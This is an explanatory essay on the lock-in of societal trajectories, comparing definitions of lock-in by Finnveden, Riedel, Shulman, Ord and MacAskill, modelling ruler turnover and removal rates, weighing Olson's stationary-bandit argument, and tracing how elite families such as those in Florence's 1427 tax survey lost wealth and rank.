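# Lock-in of societal trajectories and the danger of power without turnover

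## What lock-in means, and what counts as turnover

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of a society, such as who rules it or which values guide its rulers. Suppose two dictators are equally cruel and equally competent. One dies after twenty terrible years in office. His successor may open the prisons or lose power to a rival with quite different plans, and nobody could have predicted which in the dictator's last year. No illness, coup, revolt or foreign army ever removes the other dictator. He can still impose in his two-thousandth year what he wanted in his twentieth, so his country's future is limited to outcomes he will tolerate.

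No real ruler has been in the second dictator's position, and history offers only partial parallels. The concept of lock-in draws heavily on the work of philosophers and researchers who study the very long-term future and think new technology, especially AI, could make such a position possible. They do not all mean the same thing by "lock-in".

### Lock-in as a loss of uncertainty

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the most careful definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report on the extent to which advanced AI could stabilise a society. Under their definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if there is "notable uncertainty" before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards, meaning that far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

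Suppose ten ideologies each have a one in ten chance of governing a country a thousand years from now. A war then raises one ideology's chance to 99%, and the other nine share the remaining 1%. By this definition the war is a lock-in event, even if that ideology does not come to power for another century.

The uncertainty Finnveden and colleagues have in mind is that of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, but who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. If the ignorance of people alive at the time counted instead, a political scientist who discovered that a regime had been doomed all along would cause a lock-in by publishing the finding. Using the observer's uncertainty also allows stability to have exceptions. An institution might withstand everything except a vote of its citizens, in which case the observer's forecast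 depends almost entirely on how they vote.

Finnveden and colleagues worry most about *global value lock-in*. Before such an event, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. They also count a shorter lock-in if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is. For example, a civilisation that kept its values for a billion years and then met aliens would qualify.

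Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden and colleagues assume roughly this level of ability, and their argument requires no more. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers or principals intend. Nobody had a general solution to alignment when they wrote, and their argument about institutions in which AI holds a set of values fixed depends on someone finding one.

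### Could not, or would not

An older wording defines lock-in by what people are able to do. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential, by the kind of future they leave us stuck with: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in some terrible form that it cannot leave. In the last case, he writes, key aspects of the future are "almost impossible to change". In *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, the values that determine the future likewise "can no longer be altered".

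Finnveden and colleagues don't use Ord's definition because it leaves unclear for whom change must be impossible. Suppose a state's army, police and courts consist of AI systems that its founders built to dislike any amendment to the constitution. In one sense the systems can amend it, since they control every weapon in the country. In another sense they can't, since they will never want to. Ord's definition can't be applied to this case until someone decides which entities count and what options each of them has. The probability definition avoids this problem because the chance of an amendment is tiny on either reading.

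The definition has a drawback, which its authors admit. It doesn't distinguish a rash government that permanently fixes its first guess about the good society from a thoughtful society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument, because both can have a very low probability of change. Ord's wording distinguishes them better, since the thoughtful society could change course whenever it liked.

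MacAskill, a philosopher who has written widely on the long-term future, would rather avoid the term "lock-in" for most purposes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he focuses on effects that meet three conditions. They could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way, they last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, and they predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. The first condition is ordinary path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The second makes it persistent, and the third gives it a direction. He guesses that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be.

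MacAskill's main complaint about the term "lock-in" is that it suggests change is impossible. A ruler might be able to free the press tomorrow by signing a decree, with nobody to stop him, and still never sign it. His society is not locked in if the definition requires that people be unable to change things, but MacAskill regards rulers who could change things and won't as one of the central cases the concept should capture.

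MacAskill thinks the obvious repair, calling a society locked in when its present state is very likely to persist, includes some societies it shouldn't and excludes others it should include. In probability theory, such a state would be an absorbing state, which a system can enter but has zero probability of leaving. Under a loose description of the state, a pleasant and open society that happens to last for thousands of years counts as locked in, which seems wrong. Under a strict description, a society doomed to swing between boom and bust forever does not count, because its state keeps changing. MacAskill adds in a footnote that the term "lock-in" caused confusion while he was drafting the essay, and that it can lead people to underrate how much they could achieve by changing a trajectory that is not yet fixed.

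Much of this dispute is about what "lock-in" means. MacAskill calls the definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman the best he knows. He concludes from it that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". He is right that there is no sharp boundary, but his third condition does add something. If a coin toss decided which of two equally good religions would prevail forever, it would be a lock-in event but would give no reason to expect a better or worse future.

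### Values and power

The definition of global value lock-in refers to "powerful actors" without specifying who they are. They might be one family for a million years or a new set of people every decade. This is a reason to distinguish *value lock-in* from *power lock-in*. Value lock-in concerns the values that powerful actors hold, regardless of who those actors are. Power lock-in concerns which person, family, group or regime holds power, whatever they believe.

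| | Who holds power stays open | Who holds power becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Values stay open** | Neither: a democracy in which governments lose elections and voters change their minds | Power lock-in alone: a dynasty that never loses the throne, though its heirs disagree about everything else |
| **Values become fixed** | Value lock-in alone: a creed that every new ruling house adopts, long after its founders are dead | Both: a dictator who never dies, never changes his mind and staffs the state with copies of himself |

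The dynasty has a small-scale precedent in Tudor England. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered her subjects to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. MacAskill cites the two queens as examples of rulers suppressing rival beliefs, but they also show that a family can keep the crown while the official religion changes.

Confucianism is the nearest historical match for the creed. According to the video series A Happier World, it began in a period of war and philosophical experiment, when many schools competed. The Han dynasty later made it official, and it shaped Chinese government for well over a thousand years, even as dynasties overthrew one another. The bottom right-hand cell has no precedent. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, uploading his mind to a computer or training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling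 the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

None of the historical cases is lock-in in the strict sense, because none permanently closed off the alternatives. They are better described as *entrenchment*, meaning steps that make a position or rule harder to remove without making it permanent.

MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the persistence of any individual or regime. That seems right for judging the far future, since fixing who rules does not fix what the ruler will want. MacAskill allows that a world dictator might give up power or reconsider, but fixing who rules makes everything depend on whether that one ruler does so. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, describes value lock-in more strictly, as the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. Under the definition of Finnveden and colleagues, those values can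 keep changing as long as they stay inside the smaller set.

### Three levels of turnover

Turnover is the replacement of those who hold power, whether a person, a family or faction, or a whole regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) show in *New Data Set* that the fall of a dictator does not always replace all three. They recorded the beginning and end of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the basic rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policies.

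Only about 45% of leadership changes in these autocracies led to a change of regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes ended in democracy. The death of the first dictator in the opening comparison therefore creates an opportunity for change, but often the regime survives. Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt hoping to end his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime continued under the same rules.

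The gap between leader turnover and regime turnover varies with the kind of autocracy. In monarchies, about 5% of rulers were ousted each year, while about 2% of monarchies fell. In military regimes, 16 to 20% of leaders lost office each year, and about 13% of the regimes fell. (These rates leave out leaders who died naturally or were removed by a foreign invasion, so leaders changed more often than the figures suggest.) Where one man dominated the state, the two rates were close together. This fits a later finding in *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018) that the death of a dictator who has concentrated power in his own hands is especially likely to throw the regime into crisis.

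Over the last hundred years, Iran has seen most of the possible combinations of change in person, family and regime. Reza Shah Pahlavi founded a monarchy in 1925 and his son succeeded him, which changed the person in power but not the family or the regime. The revolution of 1979 replaced all three. When Ali Khamenei followed Ruhollah Khomeini as supreme leader in 1989, the person and the family changed but the clerical regime stayed.

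In 2026, US-Israeli air strikes killed Khamenei, and the 88 clerics of the Assembly of Experts chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, according to CNN's *Iran names slain supreme leader's son as successor* (2026). Formally, only the person changed, but it is unclear whether the ruling faction changed too. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures as leading decisions since the killing, and Mojtaba's own power as uncertain. Power may therefore have shifted to a faction even though it appears to have stayed in the family.

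The succession also fits awkwardly in the table of values and power. In *Mojtaba Khamenei*, a June 2026 profile carried by Space War, AFP found that the son's written messages repeated his father's confrontational ideology, so some values survived the change of leader. But the regime also survived the loss of a founding principle, because power passed from father to son, a practice the revolution had seemed to end.

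A regime can also change while the same leader stays in power. Geddes and colleagues date the start of some autocracies to the day an elected government changed the rules to limit competition in later elections. Ferdinand Marcos won the presidency of the Philippines in 1965 and was still in office when he declared martial law in 1972, so a data set that tracked only leaders would miss the change of regime.

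### Hard cases

Human extinction is a lock-in event for Finnveden and colleagues, and it fits Ord's wording too. It would make the absence of humans permanent, but it may leave open whether civilisation returns. MacAskill puts the chance above 50% that, if people died out and most other mammals did not, some other species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If all life on Earth perished, he thinks it about even that aliens would one day settle our part of the cosmos. He presents both figures as guesses, and the point does not depend on them. Extinction is not turnover either, because it removes every ruler on Earth but no one in the society replaces them.

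A society stuck in a permanent cycle of boom and bust is locked in, but a definition based on whether a state persists would miss this. The probability definition can cover the case if the feature is chosen with care. Whether the society will be rich or poor in the year 5000 remains open, but it no longer has any chance of escaping the cycle. Every crash might bring down a government, a ruling family and a constitution. But removing power-holders does not guarantee that anything else changes, so a society could have constant turnover at all three levels and still be on a locked-in trajectory.

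The adoption of the United States Constitution entrenched a set of values and had large path-dependent effects, but it was surely not a lock-in event at the time. MacAskill suggests that its framers may turn out to have steered the very long-term future, since their liberal values have persisted in "modified but recognisable form" for over 250 years (a slight overstatement, as the document dates from 1787). A well-informed observer in 1787 would have seen collapse, partition or monarchy as real possibilities, and the text itself provides for amendment, by a demanding procedure that later generations used to abolish slavery. If the United States were one day to build AI systems that enforced those values indefinitely, that later decision would be the lock-in, and the adoption of the Constitution would be one of its causes. Even then, the lock-in might have no single date, since Finnveden and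 colleagues expect that a society could become more stable by degrees.

MacAskill's test case is a contest between the United States and China to become the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Either country's system of government might later change beyond recognition, so no particular state of society need persist. But suppose liberal institutions have a 50% chance today of prevailing in the distant future, and that this would become 99% if one country won and 1% if the other did. The contest would then be a lock-in event, even if many regimes came and went afterwards. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the contest would still be path-dependent and would matter a great deal over a long enough future, but it would not be lock-in. Nobody can reliably tell which pair of figures is closer to the truth.

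## The argument that power without turnover is more dangerous

A dictator whom nothing ever removes sounds more frightening than one who dies after twenty years. The argument that he really is more dangerous has four premises:

1. Harmful or mistaken people sometimes hold power.
2. Turnover ends some of the harm they do, or leads someone to correct it.
3. Without turnover the harm lasts longer and errors go uncorrected.
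4. The longer someone can expect to keep power, the stronger the reasons to seize it and hold on to it.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. The second and third are plausible but prove less than they seem to. The argument also leaves out that a long stay in power gives a ruler reasons to govern well.

### Who gets power

A few cases, such as Stalin and Pol Pot, are enough to support the first premise. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill makes the stronger claim that the people likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to have "dark tetrad" traits (sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). He infers that extremely bad outcomes, such as a ruler torturing his enemies for entertainment, are more likely than if an average person became dictator.

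He offers little evidence for this. The essay's bibliography lists only two works on the minds of dictators, a *Scientific American* article by Jason Goldman and a 2020 piece titled *Psychopathology of Dictators*. Good evidence would be hard to collect, because dictators don't take personality tests for researchers and anyone who assesses them from a distance already knows about the massacres. An assessor who infers sadism from a massacre can't then use that sadism to explain the massacre.

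The claim is still plausible for rulers who fought their way up, because someone unwilling to betray his rivals will often lose to someone who is willing. It is less plausible for a king's eldest son, who inherits the throne. Heirs are uncommon among national leaders, though. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) cites a sample in which only 6.4% of leaders were hereditary.

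In their own study, they examined whether autocrats govern as if concerned about their citizens' long-term welfare. They combined indicators of health, education, other public goods and careful decision-making into one score for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. They reason that a farsighted and benevolent ruler would want these things, while a purely selfish one might not. Democracies scored more than 0.85 standard deviations higher in every decade, even after the researchers adjusted for background differences between countries.

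Growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, and some autocracies grow very fast. Millemaci and colleagues found no such spread in their benevolence score, which suggests that the averages don't hide a few excellent autocrats. At any threshold score, the share of democracies that reached it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. They conclude that fast growth under autocracy probably comes from the regime's self-interest rather than benevolent leadership.

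This evidence concerns results rather than character, so a kind autocrat with a hopeless civil service would score badly. Countries also do not become autocracies at random. Still, the evidence makes benevolent autocrats look rare. A ruler also does not have to be a sadist to do great damage. Millemaci and colleagues note the risk that autocrats become cut off from reliable information. Even a well-meaning autocrat may then persist with a ruinous policy because nobody tells him it is failing.

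### What turnover corrects

Suppose half of all potential rulers are bad, and every new ruler comes from the same pool. A country with regular turnover can expect to spend about 500 of the next 1,000 years under bad rulers. If the first ruler stays for the whole period, the country has a 50% chance of 1,000 bad years and a 50% chance of none. Turnover makes these extremes less likely, but the expected number of bad years is 500 in both cases.

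Turnover has some value because it spreads the risk of bad rule. A thousand unbroken years of tyranny may well be more than twice as bad as 500 years of tyranny interrupted by better governments, since people can rebuild in the intervals. But turnover reduces the expected number of bad years only if bad rulers lose power faster than good ones, or if a long-lasting ruler's successors tend to be better than he was.

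If good rulers have a 6% chance of losing power each year and bad rulers have a 12% chance, good reigns last about 17 years on average, bad ones last about 8, and the country spends a third of its time under bad rulers. If ruthlessness instead protects bad rulers, so that they have only a 3% chance of losing power each year, their reigns average 33 years and take up two thirds of the country's history, even though the pool of potential rulers is the same.

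The philosopher Karl Popper proposed replacing the question of who should rule with the question of whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. When they can, those who suffer under a government have an easy way to end it, which should raise the removal rate for bad rulers in particular. Voters still sometimes dismiss a good government because of a recession it did not cause, but they can change their minds at the next election.

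A country can pass the test without changing rulers often. If a prime minister wins six fair elections in a row, the country passes because voters could have dismissed her each time. A country where colonels overthrow one another every two years fails, even though it has far more turnover.

Most autocracies fail Popper's test, and their subjects seldom rebel. The economist Mancur Olson explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). If a tyrant's fall would benefit a million people, each person who tries to bring it about gets roughly a millionth of the gain from their efforts but bears all of the personal risk. Olson concludes that resolute autocrats can survive even while they inflict terrible suffering. He thinks they fall for other reasons, such as a succession crisis.

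Death removes autocrats whom nobody could oust, but it removes good and bad leaders alike. According to *When Dictators Die*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, an autocrat's death does not even create the opportunity for regime change that most leadership transitions do.

The case for turnover is stronger when rulers are mistaken rather than wicked. A successor can see what the old policy did, and usually has less pride invested in it. Suppose a ruler bans private farming because he believes collective farms will produce more food, and each new ruler has a one in four chance of lifting the ban. The ban has about a 22% chance of surviving for a century if rulers have a 6% chance of losing power each year, and about a 98% chance if they have a 0.1% chance of losing it.

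That calculation makes the overly strong assumption that no ruler ever changes his mind. But MacAskill thinks a world dictator would be less likely than other rulers to reflect on his values at length. Moral progress often depends on people having to justify their views to opponents, and a dictator never has to listen to any. New rulers can scrap good policies as well as bad ones, so turnover corrects errors only if they scrap the bad ones more often. They probably would if they could see the farms failing.

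### The arithmetic of removal rates

A ruler's removal rate, or hazard rate, is the probability per year that he loses power. If the rate stays constant, his average time in power is one divided by the rate, and his chance of lasting 100 years is his chance of lasting one year raised to the power of 100. At a removal rate of 6%, that chance is 0.94 to the power of 100, or about 0.2%. The 6% is illustrative, but it is close to the rate for monarchs in the data of Geddes and colleagues and well below the rate for military rulers.

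Now imagine 1,000 new rulers, of whom 980 have a removal rate of 6% and the other 20 have a removal rate of 0.1%.

| | Ordinary rulers (6% a year) | Durable rulers (0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 980 | 20 |
| Average time in power | About 17 years | 1,000 years |
| Chance of lasting 100 years | 0.2% | 90% |
| Total expected years of rule | About 16,300 | 20,000 |
| Number left after 100 years | About 2 | About 18 |

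The durable rulers are 2% of the group at the start, but they account for about 55% of the expected years of rule. After a century, they are about 90% of the rulers still in place. If they also tend to be worse than ordinary rulers, this small minority causes most of the harm in this hypothetical world.

The durable rulers would be easy to overlook for a long time. Half of the 1,000 rulers lose power within twelve years, almost exactly as they would if all of them were ordinary, so a historian who studied the typical reign would see nothing unusual. Rulers would also seem to get safer with time, since the group's removal rate starts at 5.9% a year and drops to about 0.7% after a century. The rate drops because the vulnerable rulers lose power sooner, leaving the durable ones, and not because any individual becomes safer.

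Even the durable rulers in this example fall eventually. A state of society with no exit would be more worrying. Suppose a society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering such a state. Its chance of having done so is about 10% after a century, 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. The total risk keeps growing even though the annual risk stays the same, because a society that enters the state once can never leave.

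If the society has the same 0.1% yearly chance of entering the bad state but also a 1% yearly chance of leaving it, it spends only about 9% of its time there in the long run. This is the best reason to care about being able to remove rulers, even when the present ones seem harmless.

More frequent turnover does not reduce this danger and can increase it. Suppose 2% of new rulers can never be removed, and the rest are removed at the usual rate of 6% a year. The country then has a 0.12% chance each year of acquiring a permanent ruler, and about a 70% chance over 1,000 years. If ordinary rulers fell twice as often, the country would get new rulers twice as often, and the chance over 1,000 years would rise to about 91%. To reduce the danger, the country has to make it harder for any ruler to become irremovable.

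All these calculations use constant rates and treat each year as independent of the last. But a person's risk of natural death rises steeply with age and by seventy is far above 0.1% a year, so a durable ruler would have to be a dynasty, a regime or a person who does not age. The 63% figure also depends on people never getting better at avoiding the state with no exit. If they learned enough to halve the yearly risk every century, the chance of ever entering it would be only about 18%.

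The removal rate might also fall because the ruler works to lower it. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably keep power for ten years. They use those years to secure power for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity", and the decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

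The doubling periods alone are not enough, however. If the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each period, they have about a 35% chance of getting through ten periods, which add up to roughly 10,000 years, and their chance of lasting forever is still zero. Permanent rule becomes possible only if the risk per period also shrinks quickly. If it falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keeps halving, their chance of lasting forever is about 81%. Whether real leaders could reduce their risk this quickly depends on technology and politics.

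### The longer prize

The fourth premise concerns incentives. MacAskill expects that much longer lives would give powerful people more reason to stay in power, because they would enjoy the benefits for longer. Self-interest would be enough to motivate them, even if they did not care what happens after their deaths. People with better motives would also have more reason to stay in power. Someone who sincerely believes in liberal democracy might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a fascist takeover in 300 years.

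A lower risk of removal makes power more valuable to a ruler, but how much more depends on the ruler's patience. Suppose each year in power is worth one unit. A ruler with a 6% chance of being removed each year can expect about 17 units, while one with a 0.1% chance can expect 1,000, or sixty times as much. But most people care less about the distant future than about next year. If the ruler values each year 3% less than the one before it, the totals fall to about 11 and 32 units. The more secure ruler's power is then worth about three times as much rather than sixty, which is still a good reason to repress opponents more.

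Some evidence suggests that the prospect of holding power for longer also attracts rivals. *Alternation through Death* (2018) covers 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and finds that violent rebellion against a dictator becomes less likely as he gets older. The leader's age has no such effect in democracies. The proposed explanation is that an old dictator's opponents can wait for him to die. *Aging gracefully?* (2018) argues that a dictator's allies make a similar calculation, expecting to gain less from backing him as he ages.

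If nobody expected the ruler to die, his opponents would have no reason to wait and his allies would have less reason to leave him. He might face more rebellions but also have more loyal support. So the fourth premise is probably right that people would fight harder over power, but it doesn't establish whether incumbents would win more often.

### Why a ruler who expects to stay may govern better

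Olson thought that subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life. His argument compares two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit steals whatever he can carry and moves on, so his victims have little reason to produce anything that the next bandit could take. A stationary bandit settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people produce as tax. He gains when his subjects produce more, so he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile and pays for order and other public goods.

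Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed the people in his territory, but he also fought bandits, including the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most of Feng's subjects apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits.

This only works if the ruler expects to stay. Olson's rule is that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more today than the tax it will yield during his remaining time in power. Suppose a mill is worth 100 gold coins and yields five a year in tax, and the ruler values each year's income 3% less than the previous year's. If he has a 6% chance of losing power each year, he values the future tax at about 57 coins, so he seizes the mill. If the chance is 0.1%, he values it at about 161 coins and leaves the mill with its owner. A ruler who expects to be gone next year behaves like a roving bandit.

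Jong-A-Pin and Mierau tested a version of this idea in *No Country for Old Men*, a 2011 working paper published in *Economic Modelling* in 2022. In their model, a dictator spreads the economy's resources over his reign, which death or a loss of power may cut short. If either risk increases, his time horizon shortens and growth falls. They then used data from 116 countries to examine how growth changed as dictators aged.

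Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's statistical model included fixed effects for country, year and dictator. These remove lasting differences between countries, good and bad years worldwide, and lasting differences between dictators, so the model compares growth under the same dictator over time. Growth fell as dictators got older. This result held after controlling for each dictator's time in office and many other influences on growth, and when using other definitions of dictatorship.

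In *Gamle diktatorer viser os* (2021), a column in the Danish newspaper Børsen about the published study, the economist Christian Bjørnskov reports that yearly growth is typically one percentage point lower when a dictator is 70 than when he was 60. A country that would otherwise grow at 2% a year would lose half its growth.

It is less clear that the dictator's horizon is responsible. An older ruler may also be ill, tired or attached to the ideas of his youth. And because every dictator gets one year older each calendar year, a model with both dictator and year effects can't detect a steady decline with age, only one that speeds up or slows down. That may be acceptable, since the risk of death rises faster at older ages, but it makes the estimate depend more on the assumed shape of the effect than the simple summary suggests.

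*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012), a study of Africa and the Near East, starts from the hypothesis that dictators who stay in office for a long time become increasingly corrupt, which worsens growth, inflation and institutions. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that this may be partly because the dictators' time horizons shrink, turning stationary bandits back into roving ones.

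Human rulers who have been in office for a long time usually have little time left. A ruler who never aged would always have a long future, even as his years in office added up. We would expect him to govern well if old dictators are bad for growth because their horizons are short, but to govern worse and worse if the problem is that long power corrupts. We can't easily tell from data on rulers who age which effect would be stronger.

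Other evidence that Millemaci and colleagues review is similarly mixed. Clague and colleagues (1996) think autocrats with long tenures are likely to achieve better outcomes. Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) found some evidence of higher growth under hereditary leaders, who have heirs to think about, but only where constraints on the executive were weak. But Robinson (1998) pointed out that some autocrats presided over economic collapse despite having a large personal stake in the economy. The amount of capital a country has when a dictator takes over may also matter. *Political Instability and Growth in Dictatorships* (Overland, Simons and Spagat, 2000) presents a theoretical model in which the country's capital determines whether its economy grows or shrinks, and a dictator who starts with too little plunders it.

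Two further points favour rulers who stay. Turnover removes good rulers along with bad ones, and a country with a wise and honest king might reasonably want to keep him. Successions can also be violent. Olson explains that dictatorships are especially prone to succession crises because an absolute ruler can't allow any body strong enough to choose the next ruler, since it could also remove him. With a removal rate of 6% a year, a country goes through about 60 successions in 1,000 years. If one in ten led to civil war, a ruler who lasted for the whole period would spare his subjects six civil wars.

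### When the argument still holds

Olson's reasoning supports long reigns much better than it supports endless ones. The ruler who values each year 3% less than the last will leave the mill alone once he expects to stay in power for about fifty years. If his removal rate is 1%, so that he expects a century, the future tax is worth about 126 coins to him. Making him completely irremovable raises this only to about 167. Nearly all the improvement in his incentives comes early, while the harm he can do by being wrong goes on growing for as long as he stays. (A perfectly patient ruler would keep gaining reasons to invest in his country, but he would keep gaining reasons to crush his opponents too.)

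A society can also have a long time horizon without a long-lasting ruler. Olson observed that democratic leaders often have shorter horizons than autocrats, but people in secure democracies still set up trusts for their great-grandchildren because they expect the courts to enforce their rights under whoever is in office. An autocrat can promise never to seize his subjects' property, but no judge can hold him to it. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected property rights, and he thought that rapid growth under dictatorship lasted for the rule of one or two dictators at most.

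The stationary bandit has reason to protect only what he can tax. Olson compares him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water. The bandit still sets taxes at the rate that brings in the most revenue. If that rate is a third of national income, he keeps raising taxes until the last dollar he collects costs the country three dollars in lost income. He can then spend the proceeds on palaces and wars. He loses little by persecuting a minority that pays little tax, and a ruler who lived off oil wells would have even less reason to care whether his subjects prospered.

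Turnover also removes good rulers, which is a more serious problem for the argument. If bad rulers are no more likely to be removed than good ones, and successors are no better than the people they replace, turnover does not reduce the expected amount of bad rule. For the argument to work, at least one of those conditions must be false. MacAskill's claim about dictators' traits would help, because it implies that people who make themselves irremovable are worse than their likely replacements, but the evidence for it is too thin to support the argument. Popper's test offers a firmer basis. Where people can dismiss a government that harms them, bad rulers should lose power sooner than good ones, so turnover should reduce the expected amount of bad rule.

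The damage done by succession itself also matters. An orderly election every few years does little damage, while a civil war every few decades might do more than a mediocre king. Removing a decent ruler would probably do harm for a generation or more if his likely successors are worse and would have to fight their way to the throne. Finnveden and colleagues point out in their Forethought report that stability can protect good institutions as well as bad ones.

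Even then, his subjects have reason to want some way of removing him. He may become cruel or confused in his fortieth year of rule, or cling to a policy that made sense in his tenth. Having a way to remove him would still let them keep him for as long as he governs well.

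## How elite families lost their wealth and rank

A family can stay powerful for much longer than a human lifetime by passing its property, titles and connections from one generation to the next. In principle this could continue forever, but most of the families that dominated past societies eventually lost their wealth and rank, often without a revolution or an invasion. Some causes of this decline depend on people dying, while others would affect a family of immortals just as much.

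The Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto called this replacement of the people at the top the "circulation of elites". In his account, old elites lose their ability or their nerve, and ambitious outsiders either join them or push them out. The outsiders then become the new elite. A country can therefore replace all its leading families and still be ruled by a few people. Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of political instability, similarly argues that popular anger threatens a government only when it is organised by "counter-elites", his term for breakaway members of the elite such as the lawyers Robespierre, Lenin and Castro.

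### Too few heirs, or too many

A family that passes its name and property through men ends when a generation leaves no sons. If each man has, on average, one son who grows up to have a family of his own, and the number varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), about 37% of men will have no such son. A founder's male line then has a 73% chance of dying out within five generations and an 84% chance within ten. Rich families may raise more children, but even with an average of 1.5 such sons per man, the line has about a 42% chance of dying out eventually. It is most likely to die out early, when it depends on one or two men.

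The Tudor dynasty ended because the three children of Henry VIII who ruled England had no children of their own. The crown passed to the Stuarts in 1603 without anyone overthrowing the Tudors. When a family line ends, a daughter, nephew or adopted son may inherit the fortune, but it often ends up with a family of a different name.

Having many children causes the opposite problem. If a landowner and his descendants each have three heirs and divide the land equally, each heir owns 1/81 of the estate after four generations. For every heir to be as rich as the founder, the family's wealth would have to triple each generation. With thirty-year generations, that means growth of about 3.7% a year after subtracting what the family consumes.

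Marriage can offset the division of estates among heirs. If both spouses bring equal inheritances and have two children, each child receives as much as either parent did. Division therefore shrinks fortunes only when couples have more than two children or when heirs marry someone poorer. Many aristocracies avoided division by leaving nearly everything to the eldest son. That kept the estate whole, but younger children lost rank, and the family's position came to depend on the health and judgement of one person.

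### Less able or less interested descendants

People who found great fortunes usually have unusual ability, unusual luck or both. Their children get some of the ability through genes and upbringing, but they don't inherit the luck, and some don't want to run the family business. So the children tend to be less exceptional than their parents. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A persistence coefficient measures how much of their parents' advantage children keep on average. If the coefficient is 0.75, the children keep 75% and the grandchildren keep 75% of that, or 56%. After ten generations, about 6% is left. With a coefficient of 0.4, about 1% is left after five generations.

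Economists usually apply the coefficient to the logarithm of earnings or wealth, so that it describes ratios. If the coefficient is 0.75, the children of a family that earns ten times the average will earn about 5.6 times the average, and its descendants ten generations later will earn about 14% more than average. If it is 0.4, the children will earn 2.5 times the average, and descendants will be within about 2% of the average after five generations. These figures are averages over many families, and individual descendants may be much richer or poorer, even within the same family.

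The calculation assumes that the coefficient never changes and that grandparents matter only through their effect on parents. If both assumptions held, a family's advantage could last for many centuries only if the coefficient was very high.

### Six centuries in Florence

In 1427, Florence carried out an unusually thorough tax survey, which covered about 10,000 families with 1,900 surnames. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) used the survey to estimate how much people with each surname earned at the time. They then tested whether those estimates predicted earnings in the city's 2011 tax records, using about 52,000 taxpayers who shared some 800 of the surnames.

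Barone and Mocetti had no family trees, so they used shared surnames as a proxy for descent. A shared surname is useful evidence here because Italy has a huge variety of surnames, and the ones in the sample were nearly six times as common in Florence as in the country as a whole. As a check, they shuffled the surnames among modern taxpayers a million times. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

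"Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run: Florence 1427–2011" estimates a long-run earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that people whose ancestors earned 10% more earn about 0.4% more today. Descendants of a family near the top of the 1427 earnings distribution (the 90th percentile) earn about 5% more than descendants of one near the bottom (the 10th). The elasticity and the 5% gap together imply that the original gap was roughly three to one, so the families lost nearly all of their advantage but kept a trace of it for almost 600 years. The same comparison for property gives a gap of 12%.

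Even a trace of the original advantage is far more than simple regression to the mean predicts. The coefficient between parents and children in modern Florence is about 0.5. Over 19 generations, that would leave about two millionths of the advantage, roughly 1/20,000 of what Barone and Mocetti found.

One explanation is that families used to change rank much more slowly. The Florentine result would fit a coefficient slightly above 0.9 until the nineteenth century, followed by a fall to 0.5. Another explanation is that grandparents help grandchildren directly, for example by leaving them money or helping to raise them. In that case, a coefficient slightly above 0.6 before the twentieth century would be enough to produce the Florentine result. Barone and Mocetti can't tell which explanation is right. They also found that lawyers, bankers and goldsmiths were slightly more likely to have surnames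 that were common in the same trade in 1427, so restricted entry to some professions may have helped certain families.

Roughly 700 of the 1,900 surnames from 1427 no longer appear in the city's tax records. Some of these families died out, while others moved away or changed their names. Fewer than half of the 1427 surnames appear in the modern data, but privacy rules hid any surname with five or fewer taxpayers, and about 400 more would otherwise have matched.

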